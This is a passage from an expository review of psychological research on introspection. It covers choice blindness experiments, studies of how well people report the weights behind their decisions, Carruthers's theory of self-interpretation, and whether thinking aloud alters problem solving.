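where *β* is larger for people who choose more consistently. If the options have equal values, the probability is a half.

Suppose that a woman gives size a weight of 0.7 and the kitchen a weight of 0.3, and ignores everything else. Home A has 2,000 square feet and home B has 1,600. If the homes range from 1,000 to 3,000, they score 0.5 and 0.3 for size. A's kitchen is poor and scores 0.2, while B's is very good and scores 0.9. Which home she favours depends on her method:

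| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh both attributes | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48 | B |
| Go by size alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Count both attributes equally | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | B |
| Note only which home is better on each attribute | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |

A hundred choices are usually enough to reveal a person's method, though one is not. Because people can combine some of the shortcuts, there were six possible methods. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices, using the weights that suited each method best, and calculated how probable each method was. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time. Only about 40% of the real participants followed the standard rule.

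Participants described their weights very well. The correlation between a person's nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes and 0.57 in the one with films. They described their methods less accurately. Between 35% and 47% got the whole method right, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

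Before seeing any results, 147 decision scientists predicted how well participants would do in the experiments with homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted as much as 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. The experts' average prediction for methods, 36%, was almost exactly right.

A high correlation could still come from good guessing, so Morris and colleagues recruited observers and paired each with an earlier participant. The observer saw the same 100 pairs of options and, seven seconds into each, learned which option the participant had chosen and had to click on it. The observers then answered the same questions about the participant's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy that the participants had not received. The participants still beat the observers on weights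 by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, where the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32 respectively. Participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the right method, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

These observers knew far more than the ones in Nisbett and Bellows's study. They had seen every choice and shared most of the participants' general beliefs about why people rent homes or watch films, so neither the choices nor those beliefs can explain the participants' advantage. The observers of home rentals also did better than the experts had expected the participants to do. The experts seem to have underestimated both how much anyone could learn from watching the choices and how much people know about themselves.

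### How far the result reaches

Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to describe it later. Nisbett and Wilson had set aside such warnings as remote from everyday life. The warning may not matter much, since a similar instruction made no reliable difference in MacCoun's experiment.

The table of attributes is a more serious limitation. Participants saw the same nine attributes on every trial and then answered questions about those nine, so they never had to work out what might be relevant. A similar experiment with stockings would have asked about knit, weave and sheerness. Shoppers might have reported perfectly how much weight they gave each of these and still not known that the stockings' position had affected their choice.

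Many participants' reasons were also easy to report, because about half of those choosing homes and 15% of those choosing films relied on a single attribute. Most of them could name it. Excluding these people left average correlations of 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, so their answers don't account for much of the result. Still, making a hundred quick choices with little at stake may have pushed people towards simple rules that they could easily describe.

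Participants may also have relied on facts about themselves that the observers didn't know. Somebody who lives in Manhattan might reason that she is used to small homes and so must have cared more about location. Morris and colleagues tested this by checking whether observers did better when they resembled the participant in age, race and other demographic traits. They didn't, and participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than the rest. But two women of the same age and background may feel differently about traffic, so demographic similarity is a poor substitute for knowing somebody. The parents in Wright and Rip's study were better informed about the participants, but they still described their children's rankings less accurately than the children did.

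A woman asked how much kitchens mattered in her choices may also just consider how much she likes a good kitchen, and she could answer correctly without remembering any of the choices. That would still be introspection, but of a kind Nisbett and Wilson had always accepted. This explanation would fit the weaker evidence that participants beat observers at naming a method, which isn't a matter of taste. Researchers could test it by asking some people about their preferences before the choices began. If those answers matched the fitted weights as well as later reports did, the later reports would be much weaker evidence that people had observed themselves choosing.

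People may also know their reasons better for some kinds of choice than for others. In *What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had apparently influenced them most, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. This looks very different from the result for homes, but 27 choices is only three per attribute. Morris and colleagues used 100 trials because their simulations had shown that they needed a large number. If Farber's estimates of what influenced people were unreliable, the rankings would have failed to match them even if people knew how they had chosen. Farber found no systematic strategy in 53.8% of participants, which may mean that they had none or that there were too few choices to detect it. The thesis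 is therefore weak evidence against the results for homes and films, but it is a reason not to assume that they apply to food.

Morris and colleagues propose a harder test. An experimenter would change how people choose in a way they wouldn't expect, perhaps with a subtle visual cue, and then see whether they could report the change. If a participant correctly said the cue had made her care more about kitchens, she could hardly have inferred that from her usual tastes.

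## Do people with intact brains invent reasons in the same way?

When P.S. explained why he had chosen the shovel, the half of his brain that spoke had no information about the snow scene. An intact corpus callosum would have passed that information across, and he might have given the right reason. To extend his theory to people with intact brains, Gazzaniga therefore needs evidence that they also sincerely give reasons that can't be right.

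Nisbett and Wilson had evidence of this kind for groups, but could rarely say which individuals were wrong. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to identify those individuals. They let people choose between two things, secretly gave them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. They call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

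### A card trick with faces

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-known version. An experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice while looking at it. Participants knew they would have to explain some choices, but not which ones. On three of the trials where they gave an explanation, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a conjuror's technique to slide over the face they had rejected.

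Some participants could look at each pair for two seconds, some for five, and the rest for as long as they liked. They noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and two faces that looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions. They described an imaginary experiment of this kind to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% said that they would have spotted the swap. The experimenters then explained the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Including these later reports brought the total to 26% at most.

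Some of the reasons people gave fitted only the face they had been handed. Someone who had just picked a blonde woman, for example, can't have chosen her for her dark hair. These reasons are the closest that people with intact brains come to the split-brain patient's explanation about the chicken shed. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman claimed to have chosen her because she smiled. In those cases people seem to have given their real reason despite the swap. Many answers were too general to assign to either face because they mentioned features that both had, such as a nose.

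Choice blindness shows that people with intact brains can explain a choice they never made. But the experimenters created the false choice, and most choices in life stay as people made them, so the effect does not show whether people also invent reasons for ordinary choices. The Lund group tried to approach that question by comparing how people explained false choices with how they explained their real ones.

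### Real and false choices compared

In the 2005 experiment, raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which ones followed a swap. Explanations given after a swap scored no differently from the others on any of the three. They were also about as long, and people laughed or failed to give a reason about equally often with or without a swap. People were more likely to question their own motives after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of cases.

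Johansson and colleagues made a more thorough comparison in 2006 with 80 new participants. After leaving out the swaps that people noticed, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of false ones. Half the participants spoke briefly, and the experimenter encouraged the others to talk for up to a minute. The researchers expected people explaining a false choice to hesitate more, hedge more and use simpler language, because they had to make everything up on the spot. They counted features such as pauses, phrases like "I suppose", long words and pronouns, and found almost no differences between the two sets of explanations.

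The two exceptions appeared only in the longer explanations, not in the short ones or those from 2005. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about false ones. For approving adjectives, the figures were 4.7% and 3.7%. With more than 30 measures, one or two should pass the usual statistical test by chance. The methods could detect differences in wording, since they found more than twenty between men and women.

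In 2005 the Lund group raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reports are what need defending. The similarity of the explanations is weak support for this. As the 2006 paper notes, people do little better than chance at telling lies from truth, and software that analyses only the wording gets about 60% to 65% right. Yet liars know they are lying. If statements with such different origins can sound so alike, remembered and invented reasons might too, particularly when both are remarks about somebody's eyes. The comparison does show that a listener can't tell from a person's fluency, detail or confidence whether the reason is real.

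### Do the choices matter enough?

In a commentary published with the 2006 paper, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard welcomed the method but thought the situation too artificial to support general conclusions. Few people care which of two strangers is prettier. A participant who gets the wrong face must either accept that pointing didn't work or find something to like about the face, and the second is easier. He might also suspect a trick and be unwilling to say so. Moore and Haggard suggested trying the experiment with moral decisions.

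They also thought that people are much better at knowing that they are acting than at knowing why. When surgeons passed a weak current through a region at the top of the brain that helps prepare movements, patients reported an urge to make a particular movement. A stronger current made them perform it. The urge came before any movement they could observe, so the patients can't have inferred it from watching themselves. According to Moore and Haggard, people have no comparable experience of their reasons and work them out much as they work out why a tree fell down.

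Hall and the rest of the Lund group replied that many people have strong opinions about looks, and that they had got similar results in a supermarket. Shoppers there tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenters secretly switched the contents of the jars, then asked the shoppers to try their choice again and explain their preference. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The group also argued that politeness was an unlikely explanation, because many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were astonished to learn about the swaps. Finally, they corrected Moore and Haggard's summary of their position, saying they claimed only that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulated.

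For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which came away and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. The numbers they had circled were unchanged, so the answer of someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now indicated strong support for it.

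People corrected 47% of these reversals, either at once or when the experimenters questioned them afterwards, but 69% of participants let at least one of their two reversals pass. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. People were more likely to correct a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. The experimenters also gave people some encouragement to accept the new opinion. After a participant read out the altered statement, the experimenter summed up by asking, "so you do agree that...?" This made the answer clear, but it also meant that an authority on the survey had attributed the view to the participant.

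### Do the false choices last?

Some people don't return to their original preference after the conversation about a swapped choice ends, which suggests they weren't merely playing along. In experiments with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped choice as their own. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in such studies have come to like the rejected option more within seconds of receiving it.

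Results for politics are less consistent. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers to political statements in Argentina, face to face and online. Unlike in an earlier Swedish experiment, this did not change how people intended to vote, so people can briefly defend an opinion without adopting it. The results may differ because the two countries' politics do, or because the Swedish effect is fragile.

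### Why people let a swap pass

Weak preferences probably explain part of the effect. In the 2005 experiment, the faces in each pair were roughly matched for attractiveness, so people may have had only a weak preference even when the faces looked different. This could explain why they missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps, in an experiment that Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. However, the title *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* suggests that making a choice more personal is not always enough to help people notice a swap. Weak preferences also can't easily account for people who circled a 1 or a 9 on the moral survey.

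Poor memory for the options does not seem to be enough to explain why people miss such changes. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likeable 20 faces were. The researchers later showed them three false ratings, each three points away from the real one, and asked for their reasons. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. When told that some ratings had been false and asked to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3% of cases, and they remembered the original no better when they had caught the change than when they had missed it. Most of them apparently still had a usable memory of their opinion but did not check it against the rating they were shown.

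Grassi and colleagues think that many people notice the swap but say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the one they had rejected on 8 of 30 trials. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice, and they objected to 56% of the swaps. The experimenters then revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs on a sheet. Participants picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them. Those eight weren't confabulating, because confabulation has to be sincere.

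A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, was closer to the original and gave weaker results. Participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned at the time, and wrongly identified about 9% of the other pairs as swapped. However, in both experiments, participants' pupils widened more at a swapped picture than at one they had chosen, even when they said nothing. Pupils widen when people are surprised.

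Neither measure proves that people knew about the swap at the time. Once somebody has heard about the trick, he can look at a pair, remember which picture the computer showed him, realize that he prefers the other one, and work out that they were swapped. A wide pupil doesn't show whether he was aware of anything odd. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of hidden detection conclusive, which seems too strong for the faces, though fair for the colour photographs. They accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks. A person at a computer can suppose that he pressed the wrong key, while someone who picks up the card he has just pointed to has little choice but to doubt his own memory, which may be quite rational.

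People may also just be describing the face in front of them. If a man holding the wrong photograph says that she has lovely eyes, his answer may be true as a description but still false as an explanation of his choice. If people were only describing the photograph, we might expect them to use the present tense more than they would after a real choice, but the Lund group found no such difference. However, people might also explain their real choices by looking at the card and naming whatever they like about it. The explanations would then sound alike because people in both situations were describing the photograph, not remembering why they chose it.

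### What remains of the original choice

Several results suggest that people who accept a false choice as their own still register something of the real one. In Rieznik and colleagues' study, Argentinian participants were less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure the original choice directly. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 people who watched superimposed images of a face and a spiral and decided which to concentrate on. The images flickered in alternation, so a computer could estimate from the recording which one the person was attending to. It then displayed its answer, but on a quarter of trials the researchers had it display the wrong answer. Participants knew this might happen. They reported which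 image they had chosen and how sure they were.

Their reports agreed with the computer's estimate 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. The more clearly the recording favoured one image, the more often people reported that image, whatever the screen had shown. People who accepted false feedback were most confident when the signal for their original choice had been weak and erratic. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine traces of their own decision with outside evidence, and rely on the outside evidence when the traces are poor.

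This is a sensible account of choice blindness, but the measurement has a weakness. In training, when the researchers told people what to concentrate on, the computer was right only 78% of the time. Whenever it misread somebody in the main experiment, the supposedly false feedback was true, and an honest, confident report counted as a confabulation. This could explain some of the confident errors. The researchers ran several checks and still found the effect, but they could not know what anybody had attended to on a given trial. They also asked people only what they had chosen, not why, and a person might remember a choice well without remembering the reason for it.

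### Confabulation in memory disorders

Neurologists used the word confabulation long before psychologists applied it to shoppers and students. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1, may say that he was at the office yesterday when he has been in hospital for a month. He believes what he says and may get dressed for work. If a nurse corrects him, he may tell the same story an hour later.

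He is wrong about what happened, whereas the students who said "Tide" knew what they had said and were at most wrong about why. Choice blindness falls between the two. Participants are wrong about which face they chose, but the experimenter has deceived them, and they accept the truth when told. Doctors often find frontal lobe damage in patients who confabulate about their past, and nothing in the face experiments suggests that healthy people have a milder form of the same fault. As Johansson and colleagues point out, anyone can check a patient's story against the facts. Everyday confabulations are plausible, so the researchers had to use a card trick to expose them.

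Not every strange explanation from a patient is a confabulation. Moore and Haggard quote a man with frontal-lobe damage who tended to use any object he saw. He peeled and ate an apple the examiner had left on the desk, and when the examiner asked why, he answered, "Because it is here". They give his answer as an example of rationalization, but it sounds like a fair description of his condition.

### Carruthers's theory

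Choice blindness is what we should expect if the philosopher Peter Carruthers is right. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have no direct awareness of their own judgements, decisions or intentions. He thinks we work them out using the same mental system that we use to work out what other people think. In our own case the system has more evidence, including what we see and feel, the images and words that pass through our heads, and our behaviour. It interprets this evidence so quickly that the conclusion feels like direct knowledge. On this account, a woman who sees the card she apparently pointed to, and finds the face pleasant, concludes that she chose it because it was pleasant.

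Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who allowed that people know their own plans and opinions. He theorizes that people know even these by interpretation, and have direct access only to sensory experiences such as sights, sounds and mental images.

In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that when people reached the face they wanted through the wrong movement, they rejected it very confidently. They seem to have treated the movement as better evidence of their choice than the face itself. Someone with a clear inner view of the choice should not have needed such evidence.

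The main difficulty for Carruthers's view is that people might know many of their thoughts directly and interpret themselves only when direct knowledge fails, which would produce the same mistakes. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, participants described their choices better than observers who had seen every choice. Carruthers can reply that the participants could also interpret their own feelings and inner speech, to which the observers had no access.

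Carruthers needs a reply like this whenever people know what they are thinking without having done anything. A man lying awake in the dark can know that he has just decided to sell his car. If the words "sell the car" went through his head, Carruthers can say that the man interpreted them. But the same words might express a decision, a wish or a memory of his wife's advice, and the man normally knows which. He might know from the circumstances, for instance if he had just been thinking about a garage bill.

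It is harder to see what a person could interpret if there were no words or images at all. Russell Hurlburt gave people a beeper that sounded at random moments and asked them to note what had been in their minds just before. Some reported a definite thought without words or images. Carruthers suspects that these people inferred the thought from their situation without realizing it. Titchener had made a similar objection to the Würzburg reports of imageless thought.

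## Does thinking aloud change the thinking, and what does it leave out?

Ericsson and Simon predicted that people who think aloud take the same steps as people who work in silence, though perhaps more slowly. Researchers usually test this by comparing the scores of a group that thinks aloud and a group that works silently. A difference in scores counts against the prediction, but equal scores are only weak evidence for it, because people can reach the same answer through different steps.

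In 2011 Mark Fox, Ryan Best and Ericsson combined 94 comparisons between people who voiced their thoughts and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did. Its correlation with performance was −.03, so it accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in scores. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) reports that 47 of the studies tested plain thinking aloud, on 1,995 people, and 27 asked for explanations, from 875.

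Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this pattern, but the average effect could also be near zero if thinking aloud helped with some tasks and hindered others by about the same amount.

### Better gambles and worse sums

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had already found effects in both directions within one experiment. Twenty-four students worked on four kinds of problem. They did one kind in silence and another while thinking aloud, and for the other two they reported their thoughts after each problem. They had to unscramble anagrams such as GORRI, complete visual patterns from Raven's matrices (an intelligence test), add three three-digit numbers in their heads, and pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. One pair of gambles offered a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30.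 Their expected payoffs are about $2.21 and $2.32, so the second is slightly better, but this is hard to tell without multiplying.

Students who thought aloud picked the better gamble 20 percentage points more often than those who worked in silence, but their accuracy on sums was 14 points lower. Their accuracy on the anagrams and patterns did not change reliably. If it had not changed at all, the average effect over the four tasks would have been (20 − 14 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 points, which is close to zero despite the effects on gambles and sums.

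Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking might disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory, so the results for the sums are consistent with their theory. The results for the gambles are harder to reconcile with it. The numbers were already in verbal form and the experimenters asked only for thoughts, not explanations, so accuracy should have stayed the same. Russo and colleagues suggest that students who knew someone was listening did the tedious multiplication properly instead of cutting corners. They also took longer over each choice, about 41 seconds rather than 34. If this explanation is right, having an audience changed their thinking, not putting it into words. Either way, thinking aloud would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how people choose when nobody is listening.

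Russo and colleagues also counted the results for the visual patterns against the theory, because they expected putting pictures into words to disrupt the task and it did not. But Ericsson and Simon had predicted only that this kind of speech would slow people down. The students took 7% longer over the patterns, although that difference was not reliable either.

Each of these accuracy figures comes from only six students doing 45 problems each, so the exact effect sizes may not mean much. But other experiments have also found effects that no one would expect from the overall average. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes one in which older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices. Younger adults gained nothing, and the older adults did no better on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The experimenters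 thought that talking might help older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this.

In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013), 60 students interpreted line graphs, such as one showing how maize yield depends on nitrogen and planting density. The 15 who studied the graphs in silence and then explained them got more right than the 15 who thought aloud. Two other groups thought aloud, one without the experimenter in the room and one with a spoken summary at the end, and did about as badly as the first think-aloud group. Ali and Peebles say their results definitively demonstrate reactivity, which is too strong a claim for groups of 15. The silent students could also drop a mistaken idea before anyone heard it, while the others had to correct theirs aloud. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect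 a difference in such a simple task.

Hertzum and Holmegaard's own experiment suggests that circumstances matter too. They had 32 people play a code-breaking game while small tasks kept interrupting them. The effect of thinking aloud on how many codes people broke depended on whether a sound, a signal on the screen or both announced the interruptions. People thinking aloud also took longer to respond to the interruptions. A time limit on each guess, which the researchers had expected to cause trouble, did not alter the effect of thinking aloud.

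Some of these results may be flukes. But Russo and colleagues worried that researchers may not publish results showing that thinking aloud changed their participants' performance. They recommended including a silent group in any study that relies on protocols. That seems sensible, because the overall average covers dozens of tasks and a researcher is usually interested in one.

### Problems that people solve in a flash

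Ericsson and Simon accept that very quick steps leave nothing to report. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, suspected that talking might also prevent such steps. They tested this with insight problems, in which the obvious approach leads nowhere and any solution comes suddenly. In one problem, people have to explain how a dealer knows that a bronze coin marked 544 BC is a fake. The answer is that nobody in 544 BC could have known they were living before Christ.

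In their first experiment, Schooler and colleagues stopped students two minutes into each problem. Some then wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%. In a second experiment, the figures were 37% and 48%, and a group that worked without a break solved 51%, so the crossword had not simply refreshed people. These results fit Ericsson and Simon's account, because the students had to describe their strategies.

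The third experiment tested thinking aloud itself, and its results are much harder to reconcile with the theory. Forty students tried three insight problems and three ordinary ones of similar difficulty. Those who thought aloud did worse than the silent group on the insight problems and about the same on the others. In the fourth experiment, the difference was 35 percentage points on insight problems and less than two on ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues call this "verbal overshadowing". They think having to talk draws people's attention to whatever is easy to say, which hinders memory searches that they can't put into words.

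In the fourth experiment, some students first received a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach. Thinking aloud still lowered their scores by 22 points on the insight problems, but it now also lowered them by 29 points on the ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made people search for a trick where there wasn't one. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

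Ericsson and Simon objected to the instructions Schooler and colleagues gave. People were told to say "anything you read, questions you ask yourself and so forth", which may have encouraged them to reread the misleading problem. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, report this objection and add that talking might interfere with picturing things, whether or not the problem needs insight. At least two of the three insight problems required people to picture something, such as how to turn a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them, while the ordinary problems were mostly verbal.

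Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. Fleck and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Verbal Protocols in the Study of Insight*, gave students the triangle of coins and two other problems. The 45 students who thought aloud solved each problem about as often as the 22 who worked in silence. In one problem, the lilies on a lake double in number every day and will cover it in 60 days, and the students had to work out when they will cover half (day 59). Among those who solved it, the students who thought aloud were slightly faster than the silent ones. According to Gilhooly and colleagues, Weisberg later found no effect with 55 people in each group.

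To separate the two explanations, Gilhooly and colleagues then gave 80 people 16 spatial and 16 verbal problems, half of which needed insight. People who thought aloud did worse than the silent group on 14 of the spatial problems but only 3 of the verbal ones. Whether a problem needed insight made no difference to the effect of thinking aloud. Most of the differences on single problems were too small to mean anything alone, but the overall pattern was clear.

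Ericsson and Simon's theory can partly explain this, since people solving spatial problems have to find words for what they picture, which takes time. With only four minutes per problem, slower solvers would run out of time more often even if they took the same steps as everyone else. Schooler and colleagues had ruled out this explanation for their own experiments by showing that people who solved the problems were no slower when they talked. Their finding that insight is especially fragile now looks doubtful, but talking may still change how people think about space.

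### Giving reasons for a preference

Researchers on both sides agree that asking people for reasons can change their thinking. Schooler and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Schooler and Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, had people taste and rate several strawberry jams. Their ratings agreed quite well with those of experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Other people wrote down reasons for their preferences before rating the jams, and their ratings agreed little with the experts'.

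Both groups had tasted the same jams, so the writing had apparently changed what people said they liked, though disagreeing with an expert about jam is not necessarily a mistake. The writers' ratings also closely matched the opinions in their written reasons. Wilson and Schooler concluded that the writers had relied on whatever they could easily put into words. A taster may easily say that a jam is lumpy but struggle to describe what is good about its flavour.

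Explaining a preference can change it, which makes it harder to tell whether people know their own reasons. A woman who writes that she prefers a jam because it is smooth may be right about her current preference, because writing the explanation helped to create it. She could still be wrong about what she liked when she tasted the jam a minute earlier. Her reasons will agree with her later ratings, so an experimenter who compares the two may overestimate how well she knew her own preferences at the start.

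Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that justifying a preference will affect it, so the jam experiment is not evidence against thinking aloud. The same goes for experiments in which people who described a face they had seen were then worse at recognising it. Ericsson (2002) stressed that his and Simon's method lets people express their thoughts freely, whereas participants in the face experiments were told what to describe.

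### Checking a report against a second record

A person can think aloud without any change in performance and still give a false or incomplete account. Researchers can test for changes in performance, known as reactivity, by measuring people's answers and response times. Testing whether a report is accurate and complete is much harder, because researchers need to know what the person was thinking, and the report is usually the only record.

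Researchers therefore look for a second record of the same process, such as eye movements, the moves someone makes in a puzzle, or the time taken. None of these gives as much detail as speech. An eye tracker can show that a man looked at the 7 in a sum, but not whether he added it or forgot it. Russo and colleagues mention two other checks and find neither very satisfactory. One is to see whether a person's reports are consistent across several attempts at the same problem. The other is to work out what information anyone would need to solve the problem and see whether the person mentioned it. The second check relies on a theory of how people solve the problem, which is often what the protocol was supposed to test.

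Russo and colleagues used thinking aloud as the standard for judging the retrospective reports they collected. Some students described their thoughts immediately after solving a problem, while looking only at their answer. On average, they made 4.6 statements on the visual patterns and 7.6 on the sums, compared with 17.7 and 10.1 from students who had thought aloud. On the sums and gambles, the drop was largest for the early steps. Students mentioned 82% fewer of the first steps in a sum, but only 30% fewer of the last. This suggests that they had forgotten how they began, since an answer alone gives little help in recalling the steps that led to it.

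Other students gave their reports while looking at the original problem. For the sums, they averaged 13.3 statements, about a third more than people who had thought aloud. (The article's text describes this as a decrease, but its table shows an increase.) They are unlikely to have remembered more of their thinking than others had been able to say at the time, but they could have done the sum again and described that. Russo and colleagues therefore warn against showing people the original problem, especially if it has a standard method that anyone can reconstruct.

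Some of the extra statements may have been accurate, because people thinking aloud could have left out steps while they were busy adding. Russo and colleagues admit they can't be sure which report was more complete. Thinking aloud also made students worse at the sums, so it may have altered the process it was supposed to record. The researchers also tracked everyone's eye movements, and a third group reported their thoughts while watching a replay of their own. But the instructions asked these students to explain why they had looked where they did, which invites theorising, and the researchers advise being sceptical of those reports.

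### A shortcut that children did not report

In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern compared schoolchildren's accounts of how they solved arithmetic problems with the time they took. They gave the children problems such as 18 + 24 − 24 and asked after each one how they had solved it. A child who adds 24 and then subtracts it needs several seconds, but one who ignores both 24s can answer almost at once. Most children started giving very quick answers while still saying they had added and subtracted, and reported using the shortcut only later.

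The quick answers are good evidence against what the children said, because few of them could have done both calculations in the time. It is harder to tell whether they knew they had used a shortcut. Some might have thought that skipping the arithmetic was cheating and kept quiet about it. More likely, the shortcut happened too fast for them to notice, and they answered the question by describing the method they normally used. Nisbett and Wilson would expect this, and so would Ericsson and Simon.

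Siegler and Stern asked children for retrospective reports, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking aloud would have produced the same false statements. A child thinking aloud might have said only "eighteen", which would have left out the shortcut but wouldn't have been false. A researcher could have learned something from the missing arithmetic.

Adults leave out important steps as well. In a 1937 study that Schooler and colleagues cite, people thinking aloud about insight problems usually went quiet just before the solution came to them, so their protocols tended to be empty at the point of greatest interest. Hertzum and Holmegaard point out that Ericsson and Simon also excluded feelings from the thoughts they wanted to study. A protocol may record every number a man considers and never mention that he is bored or afraid of looking stupid, even if this is why he gives up.

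### What people say to trick questions

Researchers can learn a lot from thinking aloud even without a second record. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, used it to examine a test of ten trick questions. In one, you are running a race and pass the person in second place, and you have to say what place you are now in. Many people answer "first", but the right answer is "second". Psychologists usually assume that people who answer such questions correctly have stopped to reflect, and that people who give the tempting wrong answer have not.

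Raters listened to the recordings and noted whether people reconsidered their first answer or gave a reason for or against any answer. In a study of 99 people on a university campus, about half of whom thought aloud, 20% of the correct answers came without any sign of reflection. In an online study of 102 people, the figure was 32%. People had reflected before 29% of the tempting wrong answers in the first study and 24% in the second. One person who reflected and still gave the wrong answer said, "I want to say 1st but, umm, yeah, 1st." The usual scoring would mislabel all these answers, because it counts correct answers as reflective and tempting wrong answers as unreflective.

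These percentages depend on what people said aloud. Someone who says only "second" may have considered "first" and silently rejected it, so the raters may have missed some reflection. The raters also had to decide what counted as reconsidering or giving a reason, and they agreed only moderately, scoring .59 and .43 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the online study, one researcher did all the rating.

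Byrd and colleagues also compared the campus group that thought aloud with a silent group and found no sign of a difference in their scores. With only about 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect. Both groups had to report after every question whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which may have alerted everyone to the tricks and made the groups more alike. The comparison gives some reassurance that thinking aloud didn't change the scores, but it can't show that people said everything they thought.

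### Thousands of protocols

Coding protocols used to take so long that many studies had only a handful of participants. Waterman and Newell tried to automate the coding in 1971, but their program could handle only some of one man's remarks. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used language models for the coding. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24. Given 3, 4, 5 and 7, a player could subtract 5 from 7 to get 2, then multiply 2 by 3 and by 4.

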